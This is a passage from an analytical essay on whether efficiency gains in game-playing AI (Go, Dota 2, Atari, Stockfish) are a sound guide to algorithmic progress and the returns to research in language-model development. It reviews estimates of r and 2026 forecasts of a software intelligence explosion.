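Longer answers could explain part of the slope. During R1's training, answers grew steadily from about 500 to 9,000 tokens. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute rises with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only ten times more steps. Ord accepted that this may be part of the explanation. One possible remedy is to limit the length of answers during training.

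The reader also argued that developers had increased compute much faster than they had built new problems, which causes models to overfit to the training problems. More and better problems might make the slope steeper. Another reader observed that reinforcement learning can teach skills missing from ordinary text, so developers might spend most of their compute on it even if it scales worse on tasks that both methods can teach.

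Results since then don't settle the argument. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra set a new record on its index of maths ability in September 2026, so progress continued in a subject where answers are easy to check. But we can't tell whether the returns were better than Ord expected without knowing how much of the model's training compute went to reinforcement learning.

Even if Ord is right, his argument is about how much existing methods gain from more compute, not how quickly better methods appear. As with Elo ratings, when scores rise slowly with compute, the same improvement is equivalent to a larger increase in compute. His figures imply that each doubling of reinforcement learning compute adds about 5 percentage points on AIME, so a new algorithm that added 10 points would be equivalent to four times as much compute. If each doubling added 9 points, as it does for compute during use,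 the same algorithm would be equivalent to only about twice as much.

### Are the gains larger at larger scales?

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning with automatic checkers probably works better at larger scales, partly because a model has to succeed sometimes before it can learn from success. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of including a correct one. If it succeeds once in ten attempts, the chance is 81%. More pretraining could therefore let a model learn from problems that it previously solved too rarely to learn much from.

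The tests by Khatri and colleagues support the same conclusion. Their larger model had a higher performance ceiling, and longer answers and larger batches led to worse results in short runs but better results in long ones. But these tests didn't measure the compute-equivalent gain at each scale, and Forethought found no study that does. Gundlach and colleagues left reinforcement learning out of their study of language models but suggest that it might add more scale-dependent gains.

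The effect would be hard to measure properly. Forethought suggests that reinforcement learning matters mainly because models can apply what they learn to unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that. The result would also depend on the data and pretraining that came before, so an experiment would have to control for many more choices than a comparison of two pretraining algorithms would.

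### Early games, mature supervised learning or neither?

The evidence so far fits neither pattern. As in Go and Dota 2, large gains followed soon after the method first worked at scale, and a few companies produced many of them. But the AlphaZero and Rerun results measure how much less compute a new run needed to match an old one, while much of the improvement between generations of language models came from using more compute. For example, o3 used more than ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as o1.

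Reinforcement learning for language models does not yet have a record covering many systems over several years, as image recognition and language model pretraining do. ScaleRL resembles the start of the NanoGPT speedrun because Khatri and colleagues combined existing methods instead of inventing new ones. Progress in the speedrun was very fast at that stage and then slowed. It is unclear whether reinforcement learning will follow the same pattern, because new training problems and better starting models keep changing what it can achieve.

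## Are games a sound guide to the future efficiency of general AI?

Games are a poor guide to how fast general AI will become more efficient, but chess offers some of the best evidence on how much progress extra research produces. At the doubling time for Go, efficiency would rise 512-fold in three years, compared with 5- to 20-fold at the long-run rates for image recognition and language models. Forecasters have mostly set the Go and Dota 2 rates aside. They have instead used data from chess and Atari to estimate whether AI progress would keep accelerating if AI systems did the research. The central estimate for chess is slightly too low for sustained acceleration and the one for Atari is high enough, but neither is precise enough to settle the question.

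### Three years at each rate

A reference class is the set of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. The choice of reference class matters greatly here because efficiency gains compound.

| Reference class | Doubling time | Gain in three years |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | 16 months | 5× |
| Atari frames, or language models at 2023 scale | 11 months | 10× |
| Language models, fitted trend to 2023 | 8.4 months | 20× |
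| Go | 4 months | 512× |
| Dota 2 | 25 days | 15 trillion× |

The Dota 2 figure of 15 trillion is absurd when applied to language models. A leading language model took about 10^25 FLOP to train in 2024. Dividing that by 15 trillion leaves about 6.5 × 10^11 FLOP, roughly enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on a single token.

The other rates are all conceivable, but they lead to very different forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which is 64- to 125-fold in three years. If general AI algorithms improved at the image recognition rate, they would contribute far less to progress than larger training runs. At the Go rate, they would contribute at least four times as much as larger training runs, and limits on chip supply would do little to slow AI progress.

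Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, list the Go and Dota 2 rates but give most weight to language models. They think AI systems able to automate research will probably be language models, and the language model estimate uses much more data. They settle on a doubling time of about six months, which would mean a 64-fold gain in three years. This falls between the 8-month estimate for training and a rougher estimate of about 4 months for the cost of running a model.

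### Returns to research

A doubling time shows how fast efficiency improved but not how much work the improvement took. To connect the two, forecasters use the growth equation that helped explain why early gains might slow, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × I^λ / A^β

Again, A is efficiency, I is research effort, λ is the effect of extra effort and β is how quickly progress gets harder. The returns to research are

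r = λ / β

The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If effort and efficiency both grow at steady rates, r is also the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 18 months and efficiency doubles every 9 months, r is 2.

The value 1 is important if AI systems take over the research. Suppose that efficiency means how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. Research effort is then proportional to A, and the equation becomes

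growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, r is above 1 and each gain in efficiency speeds up the next. Progress then accelerates without new hardware, and forecasters call this a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an AI researcher that writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, those doublings last 3 months and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings last 2 months, 1.5 months and then 1.1. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within 8 months, although physical limits would slow progress at some point. The value of r is about 0.6 in the first case and 1.7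 in the second.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. An r just below 1 could still allow a lot of progress. If r is 0.83 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency rises 128-fold in less than a year.

### Estimates from chess, Atari and other software

Erdil and colleagues estimated r for five kinds of software. The intervals in the table run from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

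| Software | Efficiency doubling time | Measure of research effort | Estimate of r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Stockfish) | 15 to 19 months | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 (standard error 0.15) |
| Reinforcement learning (Atari frames) | 11 months | Authors of papers | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| Computer vision | 9 months | Authors of papers | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| SAT solvers | 24 months | Authors of papers | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
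| Linear programming | 76 months | Authors of papers | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

Fast progress doesn't imply high returns to research. SAT solvers improved less than half as fast as Atari agents but have a much higher r, because the number of SAT researchers grew slowly. A short doubling time in a game could just mean that many more people, or much more computing power, went into it.

The chess estimate has by far the best data. Erdil and colleagues combined about 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength, converted from Elo points to efficiency, with daily counts of the tests run on Fishtest, the network that checks proposed changes to the program. Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but that shortcut requires steady growth, which Stockfish didn't have. Fitting the equation to the whole history gives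 0.83. A forecaster with only the two average growth rates would have concluded that chess was far above the threshold.

The fit also provides some evidence that testing matters. If the number of tests had no effect on progress, there would be about a 0.4% chance of seeing a relationship this strong. But contributors may run more tests when the project looks promising, and Erdil and colleagues couldn't correct for this. The estimate of r is also only about one standard error below 1, so it doesn't rule out a value above that threshold.

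For Atari, Erdil and colleagues had only one measurement of progress, an average doubling time of 11 months. They started with a broad range of possible values for r, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5, and updated it using that rate and the growth in the number of authors. Each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last at the low end of the resulting interval, and 40% less time at the high end.

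The Atari estimate depends heavily on which of Dorner's target scores a forecaster uses. Dividing growth rates gives an r of 1.66, which implies that the number of authors doubled about every 18 months. With the same growth in authors, Dorner's shortest doubling time of 10 months gives an r of 1.8, and the longest, 18 months, gives 1.0, which is the threshold.

The fit's median λ for reinforcement learning, 1.48, is also implausibly high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would immediately make progress 2.8 times faster, but one would expect less than a twofold speedup because researchers often duplicate each other's work. The ratio r can still be roughly right when λ and β are both wrong, but one average growth rate is not enough to check whether it is.

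### From these estimates to a forecast

Epoch AI gives Stockfish more weight than the other domains because it has the best data. Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of the five because it is closest to modern AI. They then adjust for improvements that these series leave out. Better prompting, fine-tuning and faster ways of running models might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new capabilities might double it again. Their best guess is that r is between 1 and 4.

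These adjustments matter more than the choice between chess and vision. Applying both in full to Stockfish's 0.83 gives 3.3, well inside Eth and Davidson's range. The figure for vision, 1.44, is not far above the threshold if neither adjustment is applied. Eth and Davidson estimate both adjustments by judgement, so the chess data, though more precise, would do little to narrow their forecast.

More recent work still uses game data. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, including reinforcement learning. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else held progress back, AI would be advancing at ten times today's pace within about 18 months of full automation. They acknowledge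 that the estimates use limited data and a simplified model.

One problem is deciding whose research to count. Reinforcement learning borrowed residual connections from image recognition, but a count of reinforcement learning authors leaves out the people who invented them. The wider research effort behind the Atari gains may also have grown more slowly. If it doubled every 24 months instead of every 18, r would be about 2.2 instead of 1.66, so counting too narrowly can make the returns look too low.

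A shortage of computing power for experiments could have a larger effect in the opposite direction. In the historical data, researchers and computing power grew together, so part of the progress credited to researchers may have come from bigger experiments. A simple way to separate them is

research effort = researchers^(1 − s) × compute^s

Here s is the share of research spending that goes to compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which would put s at roughly two thirds. Doubling the number of AI researchers while compute stays fixed would then raise research effort by only 26%, and the effective r would be a third of the original estimate. Estimates of r from 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Atari's 1.58 would fall to about 0.5, and the 95th percentile would be 1.2.

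Eth and Davidson make a smaller correction, lowering their range from 1–4 to 0.5–2. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a follow-up to their report, gives several reasons to expect a weaker bottleneck. More efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments, and smarter researchers can design better experiments or stop failing ones early. Algorithms also kept improving over the past decade even as the number of experiments close in size to the largest training runs fell, because those runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips.

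Compute could also limit progress more than the threefold cut assumes. If researchers and compute can't easily replace each other, progress has a maximum speed no matter how many AI researchers there are. The follow-up calculates from estimates for other industries that this maximum could be between 2 and 100 times the current speed. It calls a limit below 10 times implausible for AI research, partly because the industrial estimates come from much smaller changes in the balance between labour and equipment. Even so, it puts the chance of a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware, at only 10 to 40%.

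The threefold cut applies less clearly to Stockfish. Each Fishtest test uses computing power as well as a programmer's idea, so the chess estimate partly measures returns to running more experiments. If AI systems produced many more ideas but the computing power available for testing stayed the same, the number of tests might hardly rise. An r of 0.83 could then overstate how much extra thinking would help.

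### Do games resemble AI research?

Games have advantages as evidence. Match results and scores are easy to verify, and the rules rarely change, so researchers can compare programs from different decades. Open-source projects like Stockfish also publish each version and the tests behind it. Leading AI companies reveal much less. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much of these companies' research spending goes to running AI systems, and training compute estimates for models since 2024 are uncertain. OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, so the growth rate of research effort may be changing too fast for older averages to describe it.

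The Go and Dota 2 systems each came from a single company that was less open about its effort. We can't calculate r from a doubling time without knowing how much the team's effort grew. Go's eightfold gain in a year gives an r of 3 if cumulative effort doubled, but only 1 if it rose eightfold.

Games are often criticised as a guide to general AI because they have perfect simulators. A Go program can play millions of practice games and always find out who won. Most useful work has no such simulator, and Chan and colleagues expect progress in fields such as biology to need slower and more expensive feedback from the real world. But AI research is closer to Go in this respect, because an AI agent can change a training program, run it and measure the result. Language models already practise maths and coding in a similar way.

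Games may be a better guide to progress in AI research than to how quickly AI becomes more useful elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case where AI systems improve rapidly at easily checked tasks, including games, maths and making algorithms more efficient, but much more slowly at other work. Algorithmic efficiency could then accelerate without a similar acceleration in the wider economy.

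A more serious difference is that a game has a single objective. A general system depends on many parts, so improving one of them has a limited effect. For example, if two necessary steps each use 50 units of compute and a new algorithm cuts one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls only from 100 units to 50.5. Researchers working on a game can concentrate on whatever limits performance in that game, while a general system has different limits on different tasks. Task-specific techniques explain only a small part of KataGo's 50-fold saving in Go, so many of its methods could also work in general systems, but they may not save as much compute there.

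The Atari series also measures the wrong kind of efficiency for the feedback loop theory, which is about how many AI researchers a fixed set of chips can run. An agent that learns from half as many frames may need just as much compute to run afterwards. The vision estimate has a milder version of this problem because it measures training compute. Stockfish is the best match of the three because its efficiency is measured by the compute it uses while playing.

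Sample efficiency could still matter if data or training time limits progress. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace of progress. They also note that training runs can take three months or more, which could slow an intelligence explosion. Learning more from less data would ease the data shortage and perhaps shorten training runs. Atari results show that reinforcement learning can make such gains for years, although often by using more compute per frame.

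### What the 2026 forecasts use

Two forecasting models from 2026 rely on language models instead of games. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which gives an r of 1. They measure capability with an index from Epoch AI that combines many tests and rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold. Progress would sustain its own acceleration if

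r × 6.5 × (increase in research effort per index point) > 1

If r is 1, each extra point would have to raise research effort by at least 15%. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025, which works out at 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is probably too high.

Using game data instead would change this result. With Atari's r of 1.58, the required increase falls to about 10%, barely above the 9% inferred from the engineers' reports. With Stockfish's r of 0.83, it rises to about 19%. The comparison is rough because the three estimates define research effort differently, but it shows that a forecaster's choice of reference class could decide whether they think self-sustaining acceleration is close.

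Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r leaves out whether AI systems can take on new research tasks. If a million copies of a weak AI system can't do a certain research task, running two million won't help. An explosion therefore requires AI systems both to take on new research tasks quickly and to become cheaper to run. Each condition has its own return, which has to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for new capabilities from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, and the return for efficiency from published studies of algorithmic progress.

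The central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capabilities (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52). Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them, so it is more likely to be the obstacle.

The choice of efficiency data is therefore very important, because uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all other inputs combined. An explosion occurs in 0% of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% of the fifth with the fastest. For a given growth in research effort, the return is proportional to the rate of progress, so replacing an 8-month doubling time with Go's 4 months would double the return. That change, based on two Go programs, could raise the forecast probability of an explosion from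 50% to near certainty.

Game data could help assess only the efficiency condition, because the data series for Go, Atari and chess don't measure how quickly AI systems take on new tasks.

### How much weight game evidence can bear

The Dota 2 result should have no weight in a forecast of general efficiency. Much of its saving came from not repeating the development work, and its doubling time depends almost entirely on which dates one compares.

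Go should get a small weight in forecasts as an example of how much efficiency can change in a year when a capable team improves a recent system. Extending its rate over several years is unsound because the gain may have come during an early burst. Forecasters who include Go also need to average doublings instead of multiples. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance to the Go rate and a 90% chance to a doubling time of 11 months. Averaging the three-year multiples gives a gain of about 60-fold, mostly because of the Go rate. Averaging the doublings gives 3.8, or about 14-fold.

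The Atari series is stronger evidence because it covers several years and many agents, and later results broadly continued the trend. It is reasonable evidence that reinforcement learning can keep halving the experience it needs every 10 to 18 months. It is much weaker evidence about training compute, and its estimate of r is too imprecise to show whether reinforcement learning is above or below the threshold.

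Stockfish provides the strongest evidence from games about returns to research, because its record has hundreds of measurements and tracks the kind of efficiency that the theory requires. It suggests that a mature project with one clear objective can have returns (r) close to 1, but probably not far above it. Testing whether that holds for language models requires data that only AI companies have, especially how fast their research effort is growing and how they divide it between people, experiments and AI labour. Until they publish those figures, the chess result is a useful check on much higher estimates of r, but it can't replace a direct measurement.
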